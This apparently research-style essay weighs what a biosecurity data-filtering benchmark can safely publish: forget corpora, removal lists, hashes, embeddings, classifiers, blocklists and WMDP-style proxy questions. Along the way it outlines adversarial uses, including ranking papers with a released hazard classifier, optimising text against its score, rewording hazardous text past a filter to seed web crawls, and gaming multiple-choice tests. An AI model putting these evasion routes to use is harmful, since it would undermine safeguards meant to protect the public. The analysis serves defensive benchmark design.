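The team leaves open how much difference the expert effort makes. A careless scrape of virology abstracts might work nearly as well as an expert collection, so withholding the expert one would achieve little. Or a few hundred well-chosen papers may account for most of the expert collection's effect, so even a small leak would be serious. The test doesn't distinguish between these possibilities because it used only one corpus. It also measured answers to proxy questions rather than the ability to help with a weapon.

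An organiser could reduce this uncertainty by running a test on a harmless subject. It could filter the subject out of a model's training data, then retrain one copy of the model on an expert collection of documents about the subject, another on documents found by a quick keyword search, and a third on a random tenth of the expert collection, and compare how much each copy relearned. If the keyword search copy relearned almost as much as the copy trained on the full expert collection, the case for withholding the expert labels would be much weaker.

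Removal lists raise the same concern, and it is worse when the organiser also releases the filtered model, because the list identifies exactly the text missing from the model's training data. If the documents removed by O'Brien and colleagues' narrowest filter were of average length for the pool, they would total about 4.7 billion tokens, some 30 times as much distinct text as the relearning test used. Most of this text would be harmless and much of it irrelevant, so it might well teach a model less per token, but an attacker would not have to pay an expert to assemble it.

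A filtered model's resistance may also depend on the kind of model. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson report that filtering gave much weaker protection in a model of biological sequences, though they consider the model's abilities too modest and unreliable for anyone to weaponise easily today.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) take the other side in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. They propose five levels of restriction for laboratory data on viruses, with no restrictions on the vast majority of biological data. They argue that there is less reason to worry about releasing models openly if researchers adequately control the data someone would need to retrain a model for harm. Their proposal concerns newly created data, which its owner can still restrict, so it applies only partly to a corpus of published papers. But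 the labels on those papers are new, and the organiser controls them.

This suggests deciding jointly whether to release the models and the corpus. Filtered models are valuable to other researchers, who could not afford to train their own, and they are fairly safe to release while good retraining data is scarce. Publishing a forget corpus makes every filtered model less safe, including those that other groups have already released and cannot take back.

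### Was it right to withhold the removed documents?

The two teams with the most experience made different choices about what to release. The WMDP team lets people download its biology forget corpus if they register. Registration leaves a record of who has the corpus, but how many people it keeps out depends on how carefully someone vets the requests. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents that their filters removed.

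Experts chose the WMDP papers, while the removed documents come largely from a keyword search. In the random samples that O'Brien and colleagues printed, the filter had removed an article about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a question about protecting software from being copied. They concede that their filters probably have high false-positive rates, and say they can be relatively open because the knowledge they filtered is a proxy for dangerous knowledge and is not unsafe in itself.

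The case for withholding the strong filter's list is therefore weak. Its enrichment is at most 12, so it would help an attacker less than the WMDP corpus that registered users can already download. The team did only a modest study of what it had removed, and outsiders could have used the list to work out how to remove less.

Whether to publish the narrowest filter's list is harder to decide, because its enrichment could be nine times higher and nobody has measured how hazardous the list is. Publishing one list and withholding the other would also be odd, since the narrowest filter's removals are a subset of the strong filter's and people would ask what distinguished them. A team that has no time to measure the hazard and cannot undo a release has good reason to be cautious, but a benchmark organiser will have more time and ought to measure it.

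### Identifiers, hashes, features and statistics

The organiser may hope to avoid the choice by publishing less than the documents themselves. How well this works depends mainly on whether other people have the pool.

The organiser can publish identifiers for the hazardous documents, either their web addresses or their row numbers in the pool, instead of the documents themselves. This saves storage and may avoid copyright trouble, but it gives no protection when the pool is public, because a reader can look up the document by its row number.

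A list of hashes still lets anyone who has the document pool identify the listed documents. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. Hash lists are a sensible tool against illegal images, because a website can check whether an uploaded picture matches a known one without keeping a copy, and a stranger who obtains the list doesn't have a collection of the images to match against it. In a filtering benchmark, the stranger has the document pool, so he can compute the hash of every document in it and note which ones are on the list.

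Publishing hashes of the labelled documents doesn't help much even if the documents come from outside the pool. The WMDP papers come from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, and someone could hash the papers available there. Small differences in formatting would prevent some matches, since changing a single character changes the whole hash, but this would only be an inconvenience. Hashes protect a document only if it is hard to obtain by other means, such as an unpublished test passage that an expert wrote for the benchmark. They are quite useful for such passages, because entrants can check that their training data does not contain an exact copy.

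The organiser could mix a secret key into the calculation so that only it can compute the codes. Entrants could then ask the organiser whether a given document is on the list. But someone could ask about every document in the pool, so the organiser would have to limit the number of questions, and entrants could no longer train a filter on the labels without the organiser's help.

The organiser can go a step further and replace each labelled document with numerical features, such as how often certain words occur, or an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes to represent the text's meaning. Entrants can train a classifier on these features without seeing the text. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly recommend storing derived features of genetic data instead of raw sequences where feasible. But their recommendation is for data in a secure research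 environment that users cannot export from, so it doesn't show that features are safe to publish.

Publishing numerical features of the documents instead of their text reveals which documents they are, in much the same way as publishing hashes. To use their classifiers on the pool, entrants must be able to compute the same features for any document, so they can search for the documents whose features match. It takes little detail to single one out. Twenty yes-or-no features allow about a million combinations, so in a pool of 410 million documents each combination would fit about 390 documents on average. With twenty-nine features there are more combinations than documents. Real features overlap, so it would take more than twenty-nine to identify every document, but an embedding has far more detail than that. The organiser could round the numbers or add noise until many documents match, but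 this would remove some of the information that a good filter uses.

Even if nobody could trace the features to a document, an organiser who released them would still give people what they need to train a classifier that recognises similar hazardous documents.

Aggregate statistics leak the least information. For each filter, the organiser can publish the share of the pool removed, the resulting models' scores, an expert estimate of how many removals were mistakes, and the percentage of removals it shares with each other filter. These figures don't identify any document, and they answer most of the questions a rival would ask. Finer breakdowns can reveal more. A table of removals by website would identify the removed page on any site with only one page in the pool, and a table by narrow topic might reveal which topics worry the experts. O'Brien and colleagues broke their removals down by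 large sources such as Wikipedia and Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers. That breakdown is coarse enough to be harmless, since people already know that academic papers contain technical biology.

Statistics cannot show why a filter goes wrong, though, so researchers also need examples. The documents about oil prices and basketball make it obvious that the filter is removing pandemic news as if it were virology, which a false-positive rate would not reveal. O'Brien and colleagues printed about a dozen removed documents, which is sensible and takes little effort, so long as someone qualified reads them first. If one document in a thousand in the pool is hazardous, up to a tenth of the narrowest filter's list could be hazardous. In that case, a random dozen from the list would contain about one hazardous document.

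## Publishing classifiers, keyword lists and labelling prompts

Publishing a filter in effect publishes its removal lists, even if the organiser keeps the lists private, because anyone can run the filter over the pool. They can also run it on text from elsewhere, so publishing a filter calls for at least as much caution as publishing the lists, although some kinds of filter reveal far more than others.

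### How one filter works

O'Brien and colleagues describe almost every step of building their blocklist. They started with papers from the WMDP biology forget corpus and had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, pick out scientific terms that rarely appear in general text. (According to their main text, the terms came from all 24,453 papers, but according to an appendix, they came from only the 15,231 in the training set.) The model then checked again that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. To remove terms common in ordinary biology, the team kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in papers from the forget corpus. This left 6,178 terms.

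Any document with two or more of these terms went on to a second stage. A simple text search can check for the terms, so this step takes almost no compute, but 56% of the documents it flagged in a test set that included web pages were harmless.

The second stage was a classifier. The team trained ModernBERT-Large, a small open language model, on 198,184 labelled documents to tell biothreat-related text from everything else. Almost all the expert-labelled papers were in journal style, so a language model rewrote them as lectures, exams and articles. Llama also labelled about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged, and marked roughly 8,500 of them (11%) as containing the knowledge the team wanted to remove. If those documents were typical, nearly nine in ten of the blocklist's removals were unnecessary.

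The classifier gives each document a score between 0 and 1, and the team chose a threshold above which to remove it. The choice made a large difference, as the figures for the later stage of training show:

| Filter | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 9.36% |
| Blocklist, then classifier with a threshold of 0.0105 | 4.96% |
| Blocklist, then classifier with a threshold of 0.5 | 2.02% |

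O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code, thresholds, training settings, the prompts they used with Llama and a random sample of 100 blocklist terms. Their Hugging Face collection contains neither the classifier nor the full blocklist. An organiser who also wants to publish the code without the classifier or full blocklist should look through it first, because keyword filters usually read their terms from a file that is easy to leave in the program's folder.

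### What a released classifier offers a malicious user

Most obviously, someone could use the classifier to score a journal archive or the results of a broad web search, then read only the few hundred highest-scoring documents. A keyword search already does some of this, but it is bad at separating worrying virology papers from routine ones. The classifier learned to make this distinction from tens of thousands of harmless papers, most of them on general biology. A user could also set a stricter threshold than any the team used, which would probably give a shorter and more hazardous list.

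Someone could also use a classifier to steer a language model, either by generating many answers to a question and keeping the one the classifier scores highest, or by training the model to write higher-scoring answers.

Chemistry has a well-known precedent. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, designs drugs with software that proposes molecules and predicts their properties, and it normally penalises predicted toxicity. After a Swiss security conference asked how such software could be misused, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues reversed the scoring to reward toxicity, and they published the result in 2022. Ekins writes in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the thought experiment "evolved into a computational proof". According to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the software took under six hours to generate tens of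 thousands of candidate molecules, including known chemical-warfare agents and new structures that it predicted to be even more toxic. Urbina told Scientific American, in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

This shows how little effort it takes to reverse a safety score so that it selects for harm, once someone has both the score and a program to generate candidates. It shows much less about weapons, because nobody made or tested any of the molecules and the predictions about the new ones may be wrong. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, calls the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and adds that we already have enough of them. He has a point about uplift, because someone who cannot make a known agent gains nothing from the design of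 a new one.

A hazard classifier for text is a worse guide for an attacker than a toxicity predictor. Toxicity is a property of the molecule, so a molecule with a high score may be poisonous. The text classifier measures how closely a passage resembles the labelled papers, and wrong instructions may resemble them as closely as right ones. Someone who optimised text to score highly on it would probably get fluent virology jargon, and the classifier could not supply facts that the model generating the text lacked. The risk would be higher if experts had graded documents by their usefulness to an attacker, because the classifier would then learn to imitate that judgement. An organiser should therefore find out what question the annotators answered before deciding whether to release a classifier trained on their labels.

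A released classifier also reveals a little about its training data. Models are often more confident about documents they were trained on than about other similar documents, so a high score is weak evidence that a document was in the labelled set. This hardly matters for the WMDP papers, which people can already obtain by registering, but it would if the organiser had commissioned secret passages and someone had a copy of one.

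Finally, if developers adopt a contest's winning filter, a malicious actor with a copy could reword hazardous text until it gets past the filter, then post it where the next web crawl will find it. This seems less likely to matter than sorting, since the actor would have to wait for someone to train a model on the text, but it is a reason for developers to modify the published version before using it.

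### Some filters reveal more than others

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried several kinds of filter, and publishing each would have handed over something different.

| Kind of filter | How it finds hazardous text | What publication would hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model learns from labelled examples | A scoring tool whose workings are hard to read |
| Prompted classifier | A large language model follows written rules about what to flag | The rules |
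| Holdout loss | A model specialised in hazardous text predicts similar text much better than an ordinary model does | A language model trained on hazardous text |
| FastText | A very simple model learns from words and pairs of words | Something close to a ranked list of words |
| Named entities | A program measures how densely the names on a list appear | The list |

The holdout-loss filter would be the most dangerous to release. Chen and colleagues built one version of it by training a language model on harmful documents, so publishing that version would mean publishing the kind of model that the benchmark is meant to help prevent.

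Entrants without much money are likely to choose FastText because, according to Chen and colleagues, it costs orders of magnitude less to run than their small language model. But anyone who has a FastText classifier can use it to score individual words and rank them. A contest rule that only tells entrants to publish their filters would treat a FastText classifier, the holdout-loss model and an ordinary classifier the same way.

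### Blocklists and prompts are readable

Anyone can read a blocklist without the programming needed to use a classifier. A blocklist may also draw a reader's attention to what experts consider especially dangerous, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. How much it reveals depends mostly on how its makers chose the terms.

O'Brien and colleagues printed 100 terms from their list, including "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells" and "bioinformatics". A novice who read 6,178 terms like these would learn little beyond the ordinary vocabulary of virology. The team wanted to miss as little as possible, so the list is long and indiscriminate, which also makes it a poor guide to what anyone considers dangerous.

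The blocklist would reveal more if the team also published the figures behind it. The filter keeps a term if at least 40% of its occurrences come from the forget corpus, but for some terms the share may be close to 100%. Sorting by that share would bring the most distinctive terms to the top. An organiser who publishes a blocklist should order it alphabetically and omit the figures.

Chen and colleagues compiled a different kind of list, which names harmful things that "warrant extra caution". Because these names were chosen for their danger, a malicious reader would learn much more from them than from a long list of virology terms. Adding the list to the fine-tuned classifier did not consistently improve the trade-off between safety and usefulness, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the same documents. An organiser with a similar result could leave such a list out of the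 benchmark.

The case for withholding the longer blocklist is weak. Anyone with the list could reproduce the strong filter's removals, but those are not very sensitive either. It would still be sensible to have an expert read the terms before publication. This would take about 17 hours at ten seconds a term, and deleting a few dozen revealing terms would probably make little difference to the filter.

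Labelling prompts also vary in sensitivity. A short instruction that asks a capable model whether a document contains knowledge relevant to bioweapons reveals nothing, since anyone could write it. A long set of rules is more sensitive because it may explain why one technique is acceptable and a similar one is not. A prompt with worked examples may contain hazardous passages, which the organiser should treat as labelled documents. It is usually easy to remove the examples or replace them with harmless ones before publication.

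Chen and colleagues suspect that their prompted classifier filtered poorly partly because harm is too nuanced to specify in a simple prompt. If they are right, a prompt short enough to be harmless may also filter poorly, and the organiser loses little by publishing it.

### Could someone rebuild it anyway?

The best argument for publishing a classifier is that a malicious actor could build one without help. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues made strongly supports this argument. Llama and ModernBERT are free to download, the pool is public, and the paper includes the prompts. Llama, rather than a panel of biologists, labelled the 75,000 web documents.

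The computing is affordable too. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. The team developed its filters on donated chips, so there is no bill for that work, but the price can be estimated from the $476,000 contract that covered all the pretraining. The six differently filtered models produced under that contract needed about 65,000 chip-hours at the speed the team reports, so the team paid at most about $7.30 per chip-hour. At that rate, the filtering run would cost no more than about $21,000. Rental prices change quickly, so an organiser would need to redo this estimate with a current quote.

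That sum covers only running the filter over the whole pool, which someone with a published classifier would also have to pay for. By the team's count of arithmetic operations, building the filter took about 2.4 times as much computing as running it. This included labelling the web documents, rewriting the papers and training the classifier. The building would cost about $700 if the chips were as efficient as they were in pretraining the models, or about $50,000 if they were as slow as they seem to have been in running the filter. The likely figure is a few thousand dollars.

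A malicious actor would not need to scan the whole pool either. The classifier processed about 43 million documents in those 2,880 hours, so classifying a million journal papers would take about 67 hours and cost roughly $500, or somewhat more if they were longer than the average document. Computing costs would therefore stop few people, with or without the release.

However, none of this shows that someone could rebuild the filter from public parts, because every stage used expert labels that the WMDP team had already paid for. The blocklist terms came from the expert-labelled papers, and the 75,000 web documents were ones those terms had flagged. The filter's developers adjusted Llama's labelling prompt until it did well on a set that included expert-labelled papers. About 90% of the classifier's 67,517 positive training examples were expert-labelled papers or machine rewrites of them.

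It is unclear whether someone could do without the expert labels. They might make little difference, since a modern language model can recognize a good deal of dangerous biology, or they might account for most of the classifier's ability to distinguish worrying virology from routine virology. O'Brien and colleagues had no reason to build a second filter without the labels, so their results don't show which is true.

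Before releasing a classifier, an organiser can test how much it would help an adversary. The organiser would give an outside engineer only public materials, a coding assistant, two weeks and a few thousand dollars to build the best classifier they can. Both classifiers would then score the same private sample of the pool, and experts would count the hazardous documents among each one's thousand highest-scoring documents. Suppose the organiser's classifier finds 500. If the engineer's finds 450, publishing would help a capable adversary very little. The organiser should probably withhold the classifier if the engineer's finds only 100, because publishing would then give that adversary five times as many hazardous documents in the top thousand.

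The test measures what a competent engineer can do, and a novice might manage much less. But a novice who cannot train a rough classifier may also struggle to run a finished one over a million papers. Probably few people can run a classifier at that scale but not train one, and coding assistants are likely to reduce that number further. This favours publication, although someone else could build a simple web page that lets anyone use the released classifier.

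The answer may also change from year to year. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), O'Brien regrets arguing in the 2025 paper he led that a model with a search tool adds little for someone who could run the search alone. He now thinks he relied too heavily on what chatbots could do in the summer of 2025, and says he gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that automate his experiments, even though he can code. Better agents make a classifier easier to rebuild, so withholding it achieves less, but they also make it easier to turn a published classifier and a pile of papers into something useful.

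### What other teams released

Chen and colleagues explain their methods and report F1 scores, which combine how much of the target material a classifier catches with how often its flags are correct. Their large prompted classifier scored 0.96, and their smaller fine-tuned one scored 0.94. They also give their chosen threshold, 0.939, but they do not offer the classifiers, the list of names or the labelled documents for download. Outsiders therefore cannot use the threshold or check the team's manual review, which found that the flagged samples matched what the team wanted to remove.

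The risk of publishing some newer classifiers is easier to judge. opus-research's *opus-moderation-2*, a general moderation model, was trained mostly on public collections of toxic comments, chats and attempts to get round chatbots' safeguards. Anyone could repeat that training, so restricting the model would achieve little. Despite the "bioguard" in its title, *constitutional bioguard response* detects harmful chatbot answers in general and, according to its documentation, is not specific to biology. An organiser should test what a classifier detects before deciding how risky it is to publish.

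*BioSafe-Guard*, which accompanies a 2026 conference paper, is much more restricted. It flags requests to design a toxin, so that a system can refuse before it generates a protein sequence. Its makers review every application by hand, give access only to verified researchers and forbid them to pass the model on. Yet the public description includes the name of the base model, the training settings and the method for making the 600 training prompts, which was to fill in a single template from a well-known protein database. Someone with modest skills could probably use this to make a reasonably close copy in a few days, so keeping the weights secret protects little. The restrictions may still deter casual misuse, and they leave a record of who has the model.

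### Options short of full release

An organiser could keep the classifier on its own server and let entrants submit documents for scoring, with a daily limit. If the limit were 10,000 documents, scoring a pool of 400 million would take about 110 years, so nobody could use the service to filter the pool directly. An entrant would have to use it to label a sample and then train a classifier on the labels. Eight days would be enough to collect as many labels as O'Brien and colleagues got from Llama.

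A malicious user could do the same. Whatever their motives, users can get much value from the service only by making a private copy of the classifier, so a limit loose enough for entrants won't stop anyone else. The service is safer than releasing the weights mainly if the organiser knows who is using it.

The server could also return only "yes" or "no". Without scores, users would find it harder to pick out the worst documents, or to steer generated text by checking whether a small change had raised the score. They could still copy the classifier by training their own on the yes-or-no labels. Honest entrants would be unable to see how results change with the threshold. The organiser could run that comparison for them, but if the server offered answers at many thresholds, users could reconstruct the score.

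The safest classifier to publish in full is one trained without hazardous text. The organiser could train it on a harmless subject, such as the medical text that Rathi and Radford used, and release the weights, code and training data. Entrants would then have a working filter to study and improve, which is most of what a newcomer needs. However, the filter would not recognise dangerous biology, and a design that works well on medicine may fail on a subject with fewer documents or a less distinctive vocabulary.

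A classifier trained on proxy material, like the one O'Brien and colleagues built, is more useful to entrants and riskier to release. The organiser should decide whether to publish it based on how close the outside engineer came to reproducing it. If a classifier was trained on secret, truly hazardous labels, the engineer would have no comparable material, so the organiser should expect a large gap between the engineer's version and the original. The organiser should keep that classifier private and run it for entrants.

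The same distinctions can apply to entrants' submissions. The organiser could let entrants publish any ordinary classifier trained only on the harmless data it supplied, and ask to inspect anything else before it is published. Entrants would have to declare what they trained their filters on, because the organiser cannot reliably tell from the weights.

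## Writing test questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge

Entrants will also want the questions that measure what a filtered model knows, so they can test their own models. But a good question about hazardous knowledge contains some of that knowledge, so the organiser needs questions that are safe to publish and can still be used to distinguish good filters from bad ones.

### What a question gives away

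In a harmless example, a cook melts chocolate, cools it and gently rewarms it so that it sets hard and glossy. An examiner describes a batch that set dull and streaky and asks what would most likely have prevented this: cooling it further before rewarming, adding sugar, stirring in water, or leaving it longer in the mould. A beginner learns from the question alone that batches often go wrong at this step. The correct answer, cooling it further, gives the fix, and the wrong options rule out three things the beginner might have wasted time trying.

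A test question can reveal more than its answer key. Learning which of four options is correct gives a reader at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. But if a question identifies which step of a thousand-step procedure causes the failures, it gives a novice who had no idea which one it was log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Bits don't measure danger, and few novices are that ignorant, but the calculation shows why hiding the key may protect less than one would expect.

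Withholding the answer key achieves even less if a chatbot can answer the questions. When Li and colleagues, who made WMDP, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on their biology questions, it answered 81.6% correctly, so anyone with a comparable model could rebuild most of the key.

A large set of questions also shows which topics its writers thought worth testing, even if each question is innocuous on its own. Li and colleagues concede that WMDP "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use", and give this as the reason for their elaborate review.

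A test that is closer to real laboratory work reveals more per question. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and working out why an experiment failed. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, but the skills it covers could still help someone with bad intentions. Of its 279 questions, 172 require images, and experts scored only 21.1% on the rest. A novice could not get the answers by asking just any biologist, so the answer key would be far more useful to them than WMDP's. The report also describes a Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers similar skills for pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. An organiser would have good reason to restrict access to tests like these even if no single question was alarming.

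These questions would be a poor choice for comparing filters anyway. If experts get only a fifth of them right, the small models in a filtering benchmark will probably do no better than chance, whichever documents a filter removed. The 107 questions without images are also too few to distinguish between filters that perform similarly, since a score near 50% would have a standard error of almost 5 percentage points.

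### How the WMDP team wrote its questions

The WMDP team began with threat models, which describe how someone might carry out an attack and where a language model might help. For biology, the team used an engineering cycle of coming up with an idea, designing, building, testing and learning from the result. Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions about what an attacker might need to know along the way. The team consulted outside biosecurity experts about which topics a public benchmark could cover, and left some out. For example, the historical questions touch on how past attackers released their weapons, but the team added nothing further on releasing a pandemic agent.

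The team sorted knowledge into three levels. General science, such as a school biology lesson, should stay in the model. Directly hazardous knowledge should not be in the model, and it should not be in a public test either. All of WMDP's questions come from the level in between, and they relate to the hazardous knowledge in one of three ways. Suppose the secret to protect were a famous shop's recipe for a filled chocolate:

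- A precursor is something a person has to learn first, such as how to make chocolate set properly.
- A neighbour is a similar piece of knowledge that is less sensitive, such as another shop's published recipe.
- A component is one part of the whole, such as how to make the shell.

Li and colleagues use biology as their example of precursors, chemistry as their example of neighbours, and cybersecurity as their example of components. Because many components of a cyberattack are also useful to defenders, Li and colleagues asked mainly about components that are primarily offensive.

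At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. The team immediately excluded any question that specialists flagged as sensitive by their own standards. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more specialists judged the sensitivity of each question in those subjects. Outside lawyers helped the team check the whole set against American export controls, which restrict the spread of some technical information as well as goods.

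The resulting set now has 3,668 questions, according to the peer-reviewed version of the paper by Li and colleagues. This matches the listing in *WMDP Benchmark*, a page by the Center for AI Safety, which led the project. The listing shows a dataset of about 3,670 rows that last changed on 27 April 2024. The announcement by Li and colleagues gives 4,157 questions, which presumably describes the first release. The project cost over $200,000, or at least $54 per remaining question, which gives an organiser some idea of what a new set would cost.

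The team published the search terms it used to collect its cybersecurity text, but its description of the biology corpus includes no such list. An organiser should also keep private any record of which paper each biology question came from, because others could use that record as a reading list.

### How many sensitive questions get through?

If three reviewers each catch 80% of the sensitive questions and their mistakes are independent, all three miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%, of them. The WMDP review removed 122 sensitive biology questions. If those were 99.2% of the sensitive questions the team had written, about one got through.

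Reviewers with similar training will tend to miss the same things, though. Suppose one sensitive question in ten looks harmless to every reviewer, perhaps because the danger lies in a connection to a field none of them knows. Each reviewer could still catch 80% of the sensitive questions overall, but the three together would miss about 10%. If they caught 122, they would have missed about 14. A fourth reviewer from the same field would hardly change this, but one from a neighbouring field might.

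The 80% in this example is invented, but an organiser can estimate the real figure by having two reviewers work separately. Suppose one flags 60 questions, the other flags 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The second reviewer then caught 40 of the first one's 60, or two thirds. If that rate holds for all the sensitive questions, there are about 50 ÷ ⅔ = 75 in total. Together the reviewers flagged 70, so about five remain. This estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same questions, but a small overlap between their lists would still be a clear warning that many sensitive questions remain.

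The method works only if both reviewers see every question. Under WMDP's rule of immediate exclusion, a question the first specialist flags might never reach the others. An organiser could instead mark the question as unfit for release but still send it to the remaining reviewers. This exposes a few more people to the question, but it provides the only direct evidence of how good the reviewers are.

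Reviewers who check questions one at a time can miss what someone could learn from the whole set. Ten questions about consecutive steps of a procedure may each be harmless but together outline the procedure. At least one reviewer should therefore read all the questions on a topic in one sitting and judge them as a set.

### Does the proxy work?

A proxy question is useful only if a model that fails it also lacks the hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues tested this with the 122 questions they had withheld. They gave both the withheld and the public biology questions to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, and to a copy that had gone through RMU, their unlearning method. On the public questions, the original model scored 63.7% and the unlearned copy 31.2%. Each scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, and Li and colleagues conclude that WMDP is a reasonable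 proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

This is encouraging, but 122 questions can't give a precise answer. If the withheld questions are a sample of all the hazardous questions that someone might ask, and a model can answer a share p of those, then the standard error of its score on n questions is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

With n = 122, the standard error is about 4 points for both models. A model that could answer 31% of all such questions would usually score between 23% and 39%. Differences between filters may be much smaller than this range. For example, the filter that Chen and colleagues tested at Anthropic lowered the model's score by 2.9 points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take more than 2,000 withheld questions, and people should be reluctant to write that many questions that are too dangerous to publish.

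Asking two models the same questions makes the measured gap between them a little more precise, because they tend to fail on the same ones. If exactly one of two similar models is right on a fifth of 122 questions, the standard error of the gap is √(0.2 ÷ 122), or about 4 points. It would be nearly 6 points if each model had answered a separate set.

The choice of models is a bigger problem. One knew a lot about the subject and the other behaved as if it knew almost nothing, so many biology tests would have ranked them correctly. In an early version of the experiments, unlearning lowered Zephyr's score on an ordinary virology exam from 52.4% to 22.9%, although that exam was not designed to measure knowledge of weapons. (Its score on college biology fell by less than a point, so the method was at least somewhat selective.) A filtering benchmark must do something harder, which is to rank filters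 in the same order on the public questions as on the withheld ones. Comparing one model before and after unlearning can't show whether it does.

A result for unlearning doesn't necessarily apply to filtering. RMU trains a model to scramble its internal processing of text that resembles the forget corpus. The public and withheld questions resemble each other, so the model's scores on both fell together, as one would expect. A filter removes particular documents, and it may remove those that answer the public questions but miss others that answer the withheld ones.

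The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built could easily be tuned to particular papers, because its blocklist came from a corpus that includes the papers behind WMDP's biology questions. Its effect on the public score may therefore exaggerate its effect on hazardous knowledge in general. An organiser can guard against this by dividing the source papers into two groups, giving entrants labelled documents from one and drawing the test questions from the other. A filter that had only learned to recognise particular papers would then do badly.

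Proxy questions can also underrate a precise filter. If a filter removed only the famous shop's recipe, the model would still know how to make chocolate set and how to make a shell. It would do as well on the proxy questions as an unfiltered model, so the filter would appear to have achieved nothing. A cruder filter that removed every page about confectionery would be rated much higher, and the tests of general ability would count against it only if they included enough questions about confectionery.

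Li and colleagues avoid this difficulty by making the middle level the knowledge they want a model to lose, on the theory that someone who lacks the precursors and components can't assemble the whole. An organiser who agrees can use WMDP as a direct test of what a filter should remove, but one who thinks students should still be able to ask a model about the middle level needs different questions, which will be more dangerous to publish. Li and colleagues make an exception for chemistry. They offer those questions for measuring what a model knows, but did not try to remove the knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

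### Right answers without the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. This is probably because the correct answer needs qualifications to make it strictly true, while the wrong ones can be short.

This makes it hard to know what a score means. Suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, with a success rate of g. Its score will be

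s = k + (1 − k) × g, so that k = (s − g) ÷ (1 − g).

O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model until it scored 50% on the public biology questions. If it guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, its chance of guessing correctly, g, is 0.25, and it knows a third of the answers. If it chooses the longest option instead, and this works as well on the questions it doesn't know as on the rest, then g is 0.46 and it knows 7% of the answers. The true share is probably somewhere in between, since a model is unlikely to choose the longest option every time. But if most of a score comes from guessing, even an excellent filter won't lower it by much, and the organiser may wrongly conclude that filtering doesn't work.

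O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two corrected versions of the test. For the first, they showed three other language models the answer options without the questions and dropped every question that all three still answered correctly, which left 868. If the models had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about one question in 64, so this procedure removes few good questions.

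The second version uses a cloze format, which presents each answer option to the model separately. The researchers attach each option to the question and measure the probability the model assigns to it, correcting for length. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that make no sense without the full list of options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, which left 1,076 questions.

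EleutherAI's published averages combine these two versions: 39.66% for the unfiltered model and 29.90% for the one with the strong filter. The filter removed two thirds of the unfiltered model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing, but its effect differed between the versions. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering brought the cloze score down to chance. If that means about 25%, the filtered model must have scored about 35% on the multiple-choice questions to average 29.90%.

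Some of those extra 10 points may be hazardous knowledge that the filter missed. But the models that the team had protected by suppression instead of filtering scored lower than the filtered models on the multiple-choice questions and slightly higher on the cloze questions. One explanation would fit both sets of scores. A filtered model lacks the facts but reads the question and options normally, so it can still make an educated guess when it sees all four options together. A suppressed model has trouble processing anything that looks hazardous, including the options, so it can't guess well.

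The WMDP team's own result also fits this explanation. Its unlearned model scored 31.2% on the public biology questions. A model that simply knew no biology might have scored higher, since choosing the longest answer every time would have scored 46%.

Another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues gives more reason to distrust the scores. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers to make the contents false, then trained filtered models on the rewritten papers, hoping to make the models even less knowledgeable. Instead, the models' scores on the hazardous questions often rose. False papers should not teach a model true facts, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that training on text that sounded like biology was enough to help the models exploit patterns in the tests. If they are right, a filter that leaves in a lot of harmless virology might look less effective than it is.

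The corrected multiple-choice version drops the questions on which educated guesses succeed, so such guesses may do worse than random ones on the questions that remain. If the three models had all favoured long answers, few of the remaining questions would have a long correct answer, and a model that always chose the longest could score below 25%. Organisers who make such a subset should check how simple guessing rules perform on it before treating 25% as the score of an ignorant model.

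Multiple-choice and cloze questions also test somewhat different abilities, even when nobody is guessing. Many people can recognise the capital of Australia in a list but couldn't name it unprompted. The cloze format is probably closer to what a malicious user needs, since they would ask a chatbot an open question without supplying four possible answers. But cloze scores are sensitive to wording, because a model may have learned a fact and still assign a low probability to the test's phrasing of it. The organiser should publish scores in both formats and be suspicious of any filter that ranks near the top in one and near the bottom in the other.

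Writing questions without these faults would be better still. The organiser can ask writers to keep all four answers about the same length, then test language models on the options alone and rewrite any question the models can answer. This costs very little compared with $54 a question, and it saves questions like those O'Brien and colleagues had to drop.

### Fitting the questions to small models

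In 2024, GPT-4 already scored so high on WMDP's biology questions that a better model could score only slightly higher, although it scored only 51.8% on cybersecurity and 59.7% on chemistry. Newer models have presumably closed much of the remaining gap. A high score on the biology questions is therefore of little use to a developer deciding whether to release a frontier model.

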